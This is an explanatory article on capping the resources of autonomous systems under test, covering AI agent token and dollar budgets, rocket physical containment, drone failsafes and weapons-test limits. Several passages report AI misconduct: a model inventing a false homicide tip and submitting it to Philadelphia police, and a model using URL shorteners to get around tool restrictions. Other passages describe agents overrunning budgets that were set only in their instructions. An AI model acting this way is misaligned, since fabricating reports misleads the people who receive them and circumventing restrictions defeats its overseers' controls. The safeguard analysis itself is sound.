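# Capability budgeting: resource caps as a safeguard when autonomous systems are tested

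## What a resource cap is

Capability budgeting means limiting the resources an autonomous system can use during a test, so that a failure stays small. A resource cap is a limit, set before the test, on how much the system may use of one resource, such as fuel, ammunition, computing time or money. Rocket engineers, drone makers, AI laboratories and operators of cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising or testing attack and defence) all set such caps. "Capability budgeting" is not an established term in any of these fields, and no single literature covers the practice.

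Suppose a team gives an agent 2 million tokens, one hour and $20 to find and repair the faults in a small program. An agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. This agent works by calling a language model, and the text that the model reads and writes is counted in tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. The team runs the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program's effects away from other systems. Each of the three amounts is a cap, and together they form the agent's budget. Testers can set a budget for one run, one agent or a group of agents. A meter counts what the agent has used and compares it with the caps. Docker's *Budget*, the manual page for a tool that runs agents, describes a similar arrangement. Its first example caps a run at $0.50, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes, and a side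 panel shows how much of each the agents have used.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) states the rule formally. The budget for resource i is b_i, and the amount the agent has used by time t is c_i(t). The agent is within bounds while c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every i, and the run ends once any one resource is used up, however much of the others is left.

The model determines which of the three caps will end the run in the example. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, a guide to the institute's software for testing models, gives sample prices for one model of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, 2 million tokens cost $4 if the agent only reads fresh text and $20 if it only writes. The token cap will therefore nearly always stop the agent before the dollar cap does, unless the $20 must also pay for something besides the model. A cheaper model in the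 same guide costs $0.10 and $0.50, so 2 million tokens cost at most $1 and the dollar cap has no effect. A slow model will reach the time cap first. The slowest one in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, writes 6.9 tokens a second, or about 25,000 in the hour.

Even the token needs a definition before a meter can count it. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave each agent ten hours, one graphics processor and 5 million tokens to work through millions of near-identical small tasks. Their meter weighted tokens by what they cost to process:

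c = t_in + 0.1 × t_cache + 2 × t_out

Here t_in is the number of new tokens the model reads, t_cache the number it rereads from a stored copy, and t_out the number it writes. An agent that only wrote would use up the 5 million after 2.5 million actual tokens. *R^3-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models divide a budget among problems, counts only written tokens in one setting and executed commands in another.

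### Hard and soft caps, stocks and rates

A hard cap stops the system at the limit, while a soft cap only warns someone or asks the system to stop. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a maximum flight time that combines both in a widely used drone autopilot. At 90% of the permitted time the autopilot warns the operator, and at 100% it flies the drone home. The hard cap ends the mission because an aircraft cannot simply stop in midair. Before most of its automatic responses, the autopilot hovers or circles for some seconds while the pilot can override it, so a cap enforced this way binds the autopilot but not the pilot.

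In software, a hard cap must be enforced by a component outside the agent's control. *AGIBenchmark* uses a proxy, a program that relays requests from the agent to the model, counts each one, and refuses any that would exceed a limit. Writing the budget into the agent's instructions gives only a soft cap. Ye and Tan cite experiments in which language models often exceeded tight budgets set this way, and conclude that instructions alone cannot enforce them.

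Many caps that do stop the agent still let it go slightly over the limit. The test software in *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for chip design, checks the budget only between steps, so a long step can carry the agent past the limit. Docker has the same gap, and its sample stop message reports $0.0312 spent out of $0.0300. Anthropic's *CLI reference*, the command list for the coding agent Claude Code, warns that spending can pass the cap and advises users to leave headroom. If a tool checks only between steps, a tester has to plan for a worst case of the cap plus the most that a single step can use.

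A cap can also limit either total use (a stock limit), as the 2 million tokens do, or use per unit of time (a rate limit). The charge in a drone's battery is a physical stock, and PX4 can be set to send the drone home at one level of charge and land it at a lower one. For rate limits, LangChain's *Evaluator spend* describes a weekly spending cap on programs that grade agents' work, which resets each Monday, and LaunchDarkly's *Configure token limits* describes a daily limit on an organisation's tokens. A speed limit is a physical rate limit. PX4 gives the nominal stopping distance of a multi-rotor drone as v²/2a, where v is its maximum speed and a is its maximum horizontal acceleration, so halving the speed limit cuts the stopping distance to a quarter.

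The two kinds of cap protect against different failures. Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran unnoticed for eleven days, leaving their owners with a bill of $47,000. A weekly cap of $500 would have greatly reduced the loss, but the agents could still have spent $1,500, because eleven days can fall across three calendar weeks, and the total would have kept growing until someone noticed. A stock limit of $500 would have stopped the spending at $500. But a stock limit lets an agent spend its whole allowance in the first minute, before anyone has time to react.

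A further choice is how to apply the cap when an agent can delegate part of its task and budget to another agent. In Docker's tool, agents that share a named budget draw on the same allowance, because separate allowances would let a run with N helpers spend N times the cap. Ye and Tan state this as a conservation law, under which the budgets an agent hands on may not add up to more than its own.

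### Caps, permissions, isolation and shutdown

A cap limits how much a system may use. A permission determines which actions it may take, and isolation limits where the effects of those actions can reach. A shutdown mechanism lets a person or another program stop the system. A drone can have all four. The PX4 autopilot has limits on battery and flight time, and it can require authorisation from an outside system before the motors start. It can also enforce a geofence, a virtual boundary around the flying area, and it supports a kill switch that cuts the motors, which makes the drone fall. Like a token meter, the geofence can act too late. The autopilot reacts only after the drone has crossed the boundary, so the manual recommends a second boundary further in wherever a crossing would be unacceptable.

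Claude Code has separate settings for resource caps and permissions. According to Anthropic, a user can cap the dollars and the number of turns in a run, and can separately list the tools the agent may use or forbid a particular command, such as one that deletes files. The separation is useful because an action that uses few resources can still do damage. Deleting a directory, for example, may take only a few dozen tokens, too few to reach any sensible cap. A sandbox provides isolation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives limits on internet access and file permissions as examples.

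These controls overlap somewhat. A hard cap includes a shutdown mechanism, triggered by a count rather than a person's judgement, and a cap of zero on a tool amounts to denying permission to use it. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places rate limits on tool calls under "least privilege", the principle that an agent should have only the access its current task needs. The report's ten principles also include interruptibility, the ability to stop or pause an agent, but not a ceiling on total consumption.

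How effective a cap is also depends on how isolated the test is. A test is closed if no resources can enter from outside and open if some can. Sonthalia and colleagues ran open tests, since their agents could reach most of the internet through a proxy that tracked what they used. An open test allows resource acquisition, in which an agent gains the use of money, computing, access or labour that its testers did not allot to it. A meter on the agent's own tokens does not measure computing that the agent obtains elsewhere.

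### The word "capability"

In AI evaluation, a capability is something a system is able to do, such as finding a flaw in a program. In computer security, it is a reference to a file or service that carries the right to use it and that a program cannot forge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the word to mean ability when discussing capability evaluations, and something closer to granted access when warning about agents that acquire capabilities beyond what a task requires. To a defence official, "capability budgeting" would suggest planning how to pay for military strength. A commentary from the British think tank RUSI, for example, argues that a larger defence budget does not automatically produce more "defence capability".

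A resource cap limits the resources a system can use and only indirectly its ability, but the two are hard to separate in language models. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, and testers often measure it in tokens. More test-time compute lets a model solve harder problems, an effect that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls inference-time scaling. An agent with 2 million tokens may therefore complete a task that the same agent would fail with 200,000.

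Practitioners use other names for resource caps. Rocket engineers call it physical containment when they give a vehicle too little energy to reach anyone outside a cleared area. Drone engineers use the term failsafes, the UK AI Security Institute uses limits, and *AGIBenchmark* uses "resource contract". Ye and Tan prefer "resource governance", and argue that agent software mostly lacks it. They found that all eight of the agent-building frameworks they compared let a developer limit the number of steps and the running time, but none offered a budget in money. That gap looks narrower outside their sample, since Docker, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all document dollar caps.

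### Why testers set caps

Testers cap resources to control cost, compare systems fairly, and keep people and property safe. Cost is the usual reason. The UK AI Security Institute recommends limits because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing, and a command can hang indefinitely. Lens' *Spending limits*, a guide for organisations that run agents in sandboxes, suggests a tight monthly cap on a new agent until its owners know what it costs.

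For a fair comparison, by contrast, no system should win merely by using more resources. *AGIBenchmark* applies the same limits to all fifteen configurations it tests. *HippoCamp* (2026), which tests agents on the contents of personal computers, does not equalise budgets across systems, but it states each budget in the test protocol because the results depend on them. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) studies agents that attack and defend computer systems. Its main control is a cost budget hidden from the agents, so each run also shows how the agent would have scored under any smaller budget.

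For physical systems, safety is the most obvious reason to cap resources. PX4's *Safety* describes the autopilot's protective features as "protecting nearby people and property, and hopefully also your vehicle".

A cap chosen for one of these purposes may work badly for another. *AGIBenchmark* raised two of its limits before finalizing them because they were cutting off successful work. That is sound practice for a comparison, but someone setting a cap for safety starts from the largest acceptable loss and may have to tolerate unfinished work. Giving models equal token budgets also doesn't equalize spending. Under the same 5-million-token allowance, the average cost per run ranged from $0.22 to $29.02 across the ten models that Sonthalia and colleagues tested, a roughly 130-fold difference.

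The UK AI Security Institute's software has two more cases of this. It excludes the model calls of some monitoring programs from an agent's cost limit, so that supervision does not use up the agent's budget. The reported cost of a run can therefore exceed the cap. The software also offers a "working limit", which counts the time an agent spends working but not the time it spends waiting for a busy server or a person's approval. This avoids penalizing an agent for a slow provider, but background processes in the sandbox can continue during the wait without counting toward the limit, and a run can last much longer than its working limit. The institute tells users always to set an ordinary clock limit as well.

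## The argument that a cap limits harm

A tester who caps resources for safety wants some assurance about the worst that a failed run can do. The argument that a cap provides it has five premises:

1. Causing the feared harm uses up the capped resource.
2. Each unit of the resource can cause only a limited amount of harm.
3. The meter counts everything the agent uses.
4. None of the resource enters the test from outside.
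5. The caps of all the agents together add up to a total that someone has judged safe.

If the premises hold, the harm an agent can do is at most its budget times the worst harm per unit:

H ≤ h × b

H is the harm, in dollars or some other common measure, h is the most harm that one unit of the resource can cause, and b is the budget. An agent that uses x units causes at most h × x of harm, provided that causing harm uses up the resource and h is finite. If the meter records all use and the agent has no outside supply, x is the amount on the meter. A hard cap keeps x at or below b, so H is at most h × b. For several agents the bounds add up to h × (b_1 + b_2 + …), which is why the total needs its own approval. If the largest acceptable loss is L, the budget should be no more than L/h.

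The argument applies equally to a buggy agent and a hostile one because it depends on the most harm a unit of the resource can cause, not on the agent's intent. For some resources, that maximum depends on the agent's ability. A litre of fuel holds the same energy whoever burns it, but a skilled model can do more damage with a thousand tokens than a less skilled one. A token cap that was safe for one model may therefore be too high for a more capable successor.

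The premises about metering and outside supply ensure that b is the agent's real budget. If the meter misses half of what an agent uses, perhaps because it omits usage by helpers to which the agent has delegated work, the agent can do twice the harm that its cap implies. If an agent with a $20 budget obtains another $80 of computing elsewhere, its real budget is $100 while the meter still reads $20 or less. In both cases the inequality still holds for the real budget, but the tester no longer knows what that budget is. The premise about the total guards against a simpler mistake, which is to approve a cap on each run without considering the total. A cap of $20 on each run allows $20,000 across a thousand runs.

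### When the bound is useful

Suppose a furniture shop tests an agent that tells customers when to expect a delivery, and caps it at 50 messages. Each message goes to one customer and follows a template in which the agent can fill in only the date. At worst, a wrong message makes a customer wait at home on the wrong day, and the shop pays $40 in compensation. The agent cannot mislead a customer without sending a message. The shop's mail server counts the messages and refuses the fifty-first, and the agent has no other way to send one. The most the shop can lose is therefore 50 × $40, or $2,000. If that is too much, a cap of ten messages reduces it to $400.

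The template matters as much here as the cap. An agent that could write freely might promise a customer a full refund or accuse one of fraud, so a single message could do more than $40 of harm. The shop would still know how many messages could go out, but it would no longer have a value for h.

The limit on harm per unit is easier to establish for a liquid, because its properties largely determine what a litre can do. But harm does not always rise in proportion to use. Suppose a farm robot starts a test with a full tank of 2 litres of weedkiller. Each litre sprayed on the crop destroys at most $150 worth of plants, so the farmer can lose at most $300. Now suppose there is also a pond nearby, where less than 1.5 litres has no lasting effect but 1.5 litres or more kills $9,000 worth of fish. The worst harm per litre is then $9,000 ÷ 1.5, or $6,000, and the bound for a full tank is $12,000.

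With only one litre in the tank, the robot cannot kill the fish. The worst harm per litre returns to $150, and so does the bound. Halving the budget has cut the bound by a factor of 80. Caps work especially well against harms like this, which require a minimum quantity.

The same example shows how safe caps can add up to an unsafe total. One robot with one litre is harmless to the fish, but two such robots can put two litres into the pond. For a group of agents, the tester has to calculate h from the combined budget, as the highest average harm per unit for any amount up to that total.

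### Cheap actions with large effects

Other harms need almost none of the resource. Suppose an agent with a budget of 2 million tokens maintains a company's customer records and can delete the whole database with a 50-token command. The database has no backup, so the company would lose $500,000. The worst harm per token is then $10,000, and the bound on the run is $20 billion.

The inequality is still true but useless. To get the bound down to $1,000, the company would have to limit the agent to a tenth of a token. Cutting the budget from 2 million tokens to 2,000 would make the bound a thousand times smaller, but the deletion would be no less likely to fit within the budget. Only a cap below 50 tokens would rule out the deletion, and an agent with so few tokens could do no work.

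The bound is far too high because 2 million tokens are enough for 40,000 such deletions, but the company has only one database. The value of everything the agent can reach, $500,000 in this case, is a much better estimate of the worst loss. The company can lower that figure by giving the agent a copy of the database to work on, or by withholding permission to delete. These are the isolation and permission controls that a cap is supposed to accompany, and here they provide all the protection.

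A cap on money would limit harm even less than the cap on tokens. If the delete command is free, the agent can destroy the database without spending any money. The premise that harm uses up the capped resource is then false, so the argument fails whatever the value of h.

Estimating h is also difficult when the damage continues after the agent has stopped. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One software package from the tests stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Stopping the agent at its cap would not have taken the package down. The upload counted only once against the agent's budget, even though each computer that ran the package added to the harm. To set h in advance,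 a tester would have had to guess how many outsiders would run the package before someone removed it.

### The Philadelphia police tip

An agent in another of Anthropic's tests affected people outside the company while using very few resources. On July 18, 2026, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips from the public, and the model filled it in and submitted it.

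Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. The site marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

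The tip is about 30 words, or perhaps 40 tokens. It would cost $0.0004 to write at the sample price in the UK AI Security Institute's guide, which is $10 per million output tokens. The model also had to read the page, but it would have had to do that for any task on the page. The form was free, so a cap on purchases would not have applied. A token cap low enough to prevent the tip would also have prevented the test.

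A token cap would have been more useful against a flood of tips. If reading a page and filling in its form takes 5,000 tokens, an agent with 2 million tokens can send at most 400 tips. This limits how much police time the agent could waste, but it doesn't protect against a single convincing false tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the incident, places it among cases with "minimal real-world impact". That description seems fair, but the harm could have been worse. A more plausible tip might have passed the spam filter and occupied detectives for days, or led them to question an innocent person. The filter belonged to the website, so the testers could hardly have relied on it when working out the worst case. Fortune reports that the police objected that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families".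 Harm of that sort is also hard to express in the units used in the inequality.

### Caps weighted by consequence

The obvious repair is to count actions as well as tokens, and to charge more for the dangerous ones. The tester gives each type of action a weight, w, equal to the worst harm that one such action could do. If the agent performs the first type n_1 times, the second n_2 times and so on, the cap is

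w_1 × n_1 + w_2 × n_2 + … ≤ W

where W is the largest acceptable total. The furniture shop might give a weight of 0 to reading a delivery schedule, 40 to a message from the template and 5,000 to a message in the agent's own words. With W set at 2,000, the agent can read as much as it likes and send 50 template messages, but it cannot send even one message of its own. A cheap action can no longer slip under the limit, because the budget is now in units of harm. Testers can keep the ordinary token cap alongside it to control cost.

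The weights do not have to be exact. Setting them too high is safe and only reduces the amount of testing, but setting one too low breaks the guarantee, so someone has to know beforehand roughly how bad each action could be. The shop can do this because its agent has only a few possible actions and the shop knows what each one does.

Anthropic's test was much harder to prepare for, because nobody had chosen the pages in advance. The testers had thought about consequences, and according to Bot Mutiny, their instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal details and anything destructive, but left the model free to submit forms. If the same testers had written a table of weights that day, it would probably have had the same gap. Even a tester who remembered forms would have struggled to choose one weight for them, because a search box and a police tip line are both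 forms, and the harm depends on who receives the submission and what they do with it.

A more cautious tester could give every unlisted action a weight greater than W, so that the agent can do only what someone has already considered. This would have stopped the tip, but also most of what an agent might try on an unfamiliar page, which the test was meant to observe. As a compromise, the tester could give a high weight to any action that sends information to an outsider and a low weight to actions that only retrieve it. The tester would then need to know which actions have outside effects, but not what those effects are. Submitting some harmless sign-up forms would exceed the cap, which seems acceptable in a test on live websites.

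Even with sensible weights, an agent may reach the same result by an action that the tester did not connect with it. Anthropic lists cases in which Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. In the same Fortune report, the company said that most of the behaviour it found was "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. If a weighted cap blocks one route, an agent that behaves this way may look for another with a lower weight.

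The other problem is that the formula adds up the harm of each action as if the actions were independent. Reading a customer's file and sending a message to a stranger may each be harmless, but an agent that does both can leak the file. The tester has to set the message's weight according to the most harmful information the agent could have when writing it.

### Impact penalties

Some research on AI safety tries to avoid listing harmful actions by giving the agent a general reason to leave the world alone. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) expresses the idea as a change to the agent's utility function, the score that the agent tries to maximize:

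U = u − μR

The term u is the score for the task itself, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against success. A resource cap stops the agent at a fixed amount of resources, whereas this penalty lets the agent have more impact if the gain in u outweighs the added penalty. The paper therefore recommends a limit on u, so that success at the task can never justify an enormous impact.

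With that limit, the penalty itself caps impact. Suppose doing nothing scores zero on both u and R, and u cannot exceed 1. An agent that maximizes U will not choose a plan with U below zero, so it will accept an impact of at most 1/μ. If μ is 0.01, the agent may accept an impact of up to 100. If μ is 10, it will accept no more than 0.1, and if every useful plan has an impact of at least 0.2, it will do nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, identifies the same dilemma and concludes that even with a correct measure of impact, turning the penalty into a satisfactory constraint "is an open problem."

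A correct measure is hard to find. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that a designer has to choose a baseline, the state of the world to compare the agent's results with, and then a way to measure deviations from it. For the Philadelphia tip, a natural baseline is the world in which the model never submitted the form. The only immediate difference from that world was one extra record in a police database, so a measure that counts altered records would have registered almost no impact. A measure that counts effects on people might have registered a large impact, but only if it included some account of what detectives do with tips. The designer of the penalty would have needed much the same foresight as the author of a table of weights.

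*Low impact agency* also suggests a rule that could work with either approach, which is to forbid actions whose impact is high and whose value is low or very uncertain. It gives the example of restraining a person who the model believes might commit a crime. The false tip had almost no value even to the testers, who needed only an example task on any page, so a rule like this would have excluded it if the agent or its software had recognized the form as high-impact. Resource caps don't depend on such recognition, since a meter can count tokens or litres regardless of what they are used for. They also work from outside the agent, whereas an impact penalty protects people only if the agent actually maximizes the score its designers wrote.

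## Energy limits on rocket and missile test ranges

A rocket's energy limits how far it can travel, so energy is one of the easiest resources to convert into a bound on harm. Physical containment relies on this limit to protect people outside a cleared area. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, accepts physical containment as one of several ways to meet its safety rules.

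Section 450.110 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers physical containment. The online text, the eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, requires an operator to define a flight hazard area and ensure that the vehicle lacks the energy for any hazard to reach beyond it. The operator must also clear the area of the public and of critical assets, such as facilities important to national security, and take any other precautions needed, such as controlling access or restricting the winds in which the vehicle may fly.

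"Any hazard" includes debris, explosions and toxic propellants as well as the vehicle itself, according to the FAA's advisory circular on how to comply, *Physical Containment as a Hazard Control Strategy* (2022). The area may therefore have to extend past the farthest point where the rocket could land. Wind can also carry a toxic cloud without using any of the rocket's energy, which is one reason to limit the wind conditions for a test as well as the fuel.

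Most launches involve a small risk to the public. The regulations allow up to 0.0001 expected public casualties per launch and a one-in-a-million chance of harm to any one person. With physical containment, the FAA treats both risks as zero because nobody is within reach, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how often the rocket will fail.

### Range and energy

The simplest case is an unpowered projectile that leaves flat ground at speed v and angle θ, with no air to slow it. It stays up for 2v sin θ / g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Each second it covers v cos θ metres of ground, so its range is

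R = v² sin 2θ / g

The range is greatest at a launch angle of 45°, where it equals v²/g. A projectile launched at 300 m/s can travel at most 9.2 km, and one launched at 600 m/s at most 36.7 km.

The projectile's kinetic energy is E = ½mv², where m is its mass, so the maximum range can also be written as

R = 2E / mg

Range grows in proportion to energy. A 100 kg projectile has 4.5 megajoules at 300 m/s and 18 megajoules at 600 m/s, so doubling its speed quadruples both its energy and its range. The area to clear grows with the square of the range. When the range increases from 9.2 km to 36.7 km, a circle of that radius grows from about 264 km² to about 4,230 km², or 16 times the area.

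For a rocket, the operator can limit energy by limiting fuel. Suppose a rocket weighs 100 kg without propellant, expels its exhaust at 2,000 m/s and burns all its propellant almost at once. The rocket equation gives its final speed:

v = u ln((m + p) / m)

Here u is the exhaust speed, m the mass without propellant and p the mass of propellant. The rocket reaches 300 m/s with 16.2 kg of propellant and 600 m/s with 35 kg. On flat, airless ground, a slower burn can only shorten the range. An operator who loads 16.2 kg can therefore draw the boundary at 9.2 km without knowing what the guidance system will do.

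The boundary is sensitive to loading mistakes. With 10% more propellant, the maximum range rises by 19%, to 10.9 km. If the operator leaves out 30 kg of payload but loads the usual 16.2 kg of propellant, the lighter rocket reaches 416 m/s and can travel 17.6 km. A cap in kilograms of propellant is therefore safe only for the vehicle and payload it was calculated for.

### The FAA's calculation

A real rocket changes speed, height and direction throughout its flight, so a single range figure is not enough. The FAA's circular sets out a way to draw the boundary:

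1. Find the trajectories that bound the useful mission, meaning the outermost paths on which the flight could still achieve its purpose.
2. Take the left-most of these paths and, at one-second intervals, turn the vehicle 90 degrees to the left. Choose the angle of climb that carries it farthest.
3. At the end of each turned path, find the vacuum impact point, where the vehicle would land if there were no air.
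4. Repeat the turns on the right-hand side.
5. For the limit straight ahead, find the vacuum impact point from each sampled moment along the trajectories.
6. Check whether any people or critical assets are inside the resulting boundary.

Suppose a rocket has used all its fuel and is moving at 300 m/s at a height of 2 km. If it suddenly turned left at the angle that would carry it farthest, it would land (v/g)√(v² + 2gh) = 11 km to the side, where v is its speed, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The operator repeats the calculation for each second because the speed and height keep changing.

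Many rockets would break apart if they turned that sharply at high speed. The FAA tells operators to assume the vehicle survives, which makes the boundary wider but saves them from modelling each possible malfunction. If people are inside the boundary, the operator can move the launch point, adjust the flight path or do a more sophisticated analysis. The operator can also divide the flight into phases and use physical containment for only some of them.

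Physics limits where the rocket can go, but the operator still needs surveillance to know that nobody is there. Clearing the area may be harder than calculating it. The FAA accepts "only total evacuation", which applies to ships and aircraft as well as people on land. Operators may need fences, road closures and observation flights, and they have to allow for ships that enter after the last check. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers 37 km in an hour, so an operator relying on an hour-old survey would need a 37 km buffer around a hazard area only 9.2 km in radius.

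### Flight abort

When a vehicle has too much energy to contain, the operator can instead use flight abort, which test ranges usually call flight termination. The system ends the flight if the vehicle crosses a safety limit, and may do so by shutting down the engines or destroying the vehicle. Unlike a fuel limit, it works only if it detects a problem and acts in time.

The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) lists several sources of delay, including hardware, software, communications and the safety officer's decision time. While the engine is running, even a short delay can move the landing point by kilometres. On flat, airless ground, a rocket climbing at 45° and 600 m/s would land 36.7 km away if its engine stopped. If it is accelerating at 30 m/s² and the abort takes three seconds, it reaches 690 m/s and its range rises to 48.5 km, not counting the distance it covers in those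 three seconds. In this example, the operator has to trigger the abort while the predicted landing point is still at least 12 km short of the nearest people.

The regulations also require operators to plan for lost tracking data and for failure of the abort system. The system's required reliability depends on conditional expected casualties, the average number of people harmed if a particular failure occurs. The operator needs a highly reliable system if this number is above 0.01, and a less demanding standard applies between 0.001 and 0.01. Operators must also set limits that avoid aborts which would increase the overall risk to the public, for instance by scattering debris over a town that the intact vehicle would have passed.

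Physical containment needs no sensor, radio link or decision during the flight, but it restricts the test to low energies or very large empty areas. An operator who wants to test a powerful rocket near a populated coast will probably have to rely on flight abort.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The FAA revised its launch rules during 2025 and 2026 but did not change the energy requirement for physical containment. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) brought all launch and reentry licensing under Part 450, which includes section 450.110. The same month, the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an advisory group of industry and government representatives, proposed extensive edits to Part 450. The renumbering of section 450.110 in its *Recommendation Report* (2026) suggests that the committee wanted to delete the energy condition. Applicants would apparently still have had to demonstrate that the vehicle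 lacked the energy to leave the area, so the deletion might have had little practical effect. The condition was still in the regulations in August.

Later proposals dealt with other parts of the licensing process. In October, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* listed electronic applications and the merging of three safety analyses among the main changes. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes three more proposals from November 9, open for comment until December 9. One would let an operator turn off the ability to abort during one phase of flight and restore it for a later one. Another would clarify a casualty calculation, and the third concerns vehicles that fall from orbit at an unpredictable time and place. A final rule issued the same day corrected six errors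 and inconsistencies and, according to the FAA, changed no obligations.

The proposal to allow the abort system to be switched off would give operators more flexibility, but they would have to make sure it came back on. A fuel limit does not require this step, since nobody can add propellant to a rocket in flight.

### Orbital and gliding vehicles

Physical containment cannot cover an entire orbital flight. A vehicle in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s and has roughly 676 times the kinetic energy per kilogram of one moving at 300 m/s. The flat-ground formula gives it a range of about 6,200 km, which is too low because the Earth's surface curves away beneath the vehicle. At orbital speed the vehicle circles the Earth without landing, so the operator cannot draw a boundary that would contain it. The FAA does consider containment suitable for some phases of flight, such as one entirely over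 open ocean.

The FAA lists gliding reentry as a poor candidate for this approach when the vehicle can glide a long way or steer far to either side. Air mostly slows a falling piece of metal, so the vacuum impact point, where it would land if there were no air, is a cautious estimate of how far it can travel. But a winged vehicle can use the air to stay up and travel past that point.

The glide ratio, k, is the distance a vehicle travels forward for each metre of height it loses. A vehicle moving at speed v could in principle exchange its speed for v²/2g of extra height, then glide k times that distance:

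R = k × v² / 2g

This is k/2 times the maximum range of a projectile in a vacuum. The table compares the two.

| Launch speed | Projectile, no air | Glide ratio 4 | Glide ratio 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 m/s | 9.2 km | 18.3 km | 45.9 km |
| 600 m/s | 36.7 km | 73.4 km | 183.5 km |

These figures are only estimates. They ignore the energy a vehicle loses as it levels out, and its glide ratio may be much lower at high speed. They also ignore wind and rising air, which can add energy from outside. Sailplanes, for example, can stay up for hours without an engine by circling in rising air.

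The argument for energy caps can fail in two ways. Wings let a vehicle travel farther on the same energy, so each unit of energy can do more harm than the tester assumed. Rising air also gives the vehicle energy beyond what it started with. An operator could still contain a glider by planning for its best possible glide ratio and the strongest permitted winds, but might have to clear an area many times larger.

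### Missile and drone ranges

A missile can often fly much farther than the test requires. On flat ground without air resistance, a projectile launched at 600 m/s and 75° lands 18.3 km away, but launched at the same speed and 45°, it travels twice as far. If the operator clears only the area around the planned path, a steering error can send the missile outside that area with no extra fuel.

In July 1970 the US Air Force launched an Athena test missile from Green River, Utah, towards the White Sands range in New Mexico. It came down in the Mexican state of Durango, hundreds of kilometres beyond its target. Athena's upper stages normally drove its payload down into the atmosphere to imitate the speed of a long-range warhead. The missile therefore carried much more energy than it needed to cover the planned distance, and that energy could carry it much farther if something went wrong. A smaller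 fuel load would have reduced that danger, but the missile could not then have reproduced the speed the test was meant to study.

Missile ranges therefore also rely on flight termination. The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for US military test ranges, has one for termination systems. According to the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, the FAA accepts versions of this standard adapted to the particular vehicle as evidence that a commercial launch has a highly reliable termination system.

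For an electric drone, the battery sets the energy limit. A 2 kg winged drone with a 100 watt-hour battery carries 180,000 joules per kilogram of its mass, which equals the projectile's kinetic energy per kilogram at 600 m/s. The projectile can travel at most 36.7 km. If the drone has a glide ratio of 10 and turns half of its battery's energy into useful thrust, it can fly about 92 km in still air. The drone is slower but no easier to contain, because its wings let it use energy so efficiently.

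A drone with several rotors and no wings usually has a shorter range than a winged one, because it spends much of its energy staying up. If it can fly for 20 minutes at 15 m/s, it will cover 18 km in still air but 30 km with a 10 m/s tailwind, so a test that uses a battery limit to cap range also needs a wind limit.

An empty battery stops a drone's motors even if the software has failed, whereas the PX4 autopilot's automatic return on low charge works only if the autopilot measures the charge correctly and can still steer. An operator who relies on the battery for containment has to calculate how far the drone could fly in the wrong direction on a full charge, without assuming that the autopilot will turn it around. For a winged drone, the operator also has to add the distance it can glide after the motors stop, which from a height of 120 m at a glide ratio of 10 is another 1.2 km.

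## Limits on ammunition, targets, area and time in weapons tests

A weapon that chooses its own targets can hit the wrong one without leaving the cleared area, so limiting its energy is not enough. Testers can also limit how many live rounds it carries, how many engagements (uses against a target) it may carry out, which types of target it may attack, where it may fire and for how long. How reliable each limit is depends on what enforces it. Limits that rely on the weapon's own software are the weakest, because that software may be what the testers are checking.

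| Limit | Physical fact | Separate hardware | Weapon's own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rounds | Few rounds in the magazine | Lock on the ammunition feed | Round counter |
| Engagements | Launcher that holds one missile | Firing circuit that a person must re-arm | Engagement counter |
| Target types | No other objects within reach | Firing circuit that an observer closes after identifying the target | Program that classifies images or radar signals |
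| Area | Metal stops on a gun mount | Independent tracker that can cut off firing | Geofence |
| Duration | Battery that runs down | Timer that cuts the firing circuit | Clock |

Ammunition is easier to cap than targets, area or time, since a gun loaded with ten rounds can fire only ten. If each stray round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone, ten stray rounds have about a 1% chance of causing at least one hit, and 500 have about a 39% chance. But the cap doesn't change how far a round can fly, so the testers have to clear the same area for ten rounds as for 500.

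Engagements are harder to count. If a weapon loses its target behind smoke and finds it again, its software might record one engagement or two. A drone that destroys itself on impact avoids the problem, because it can attack only once. Counting is harder still when one program controls many weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American defence think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, dozens of launchers could receive targets from the same software and would have to share one limit.

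Limits on target type usually depend on software. The sensor can also restrict targets, since a heat-seeking missile cannot home in on a cold object, but a civilian lorry has a hot engine, just as a military one does. On a test range, it is safer to keep everything except the intended targets out of the weapon's reach.

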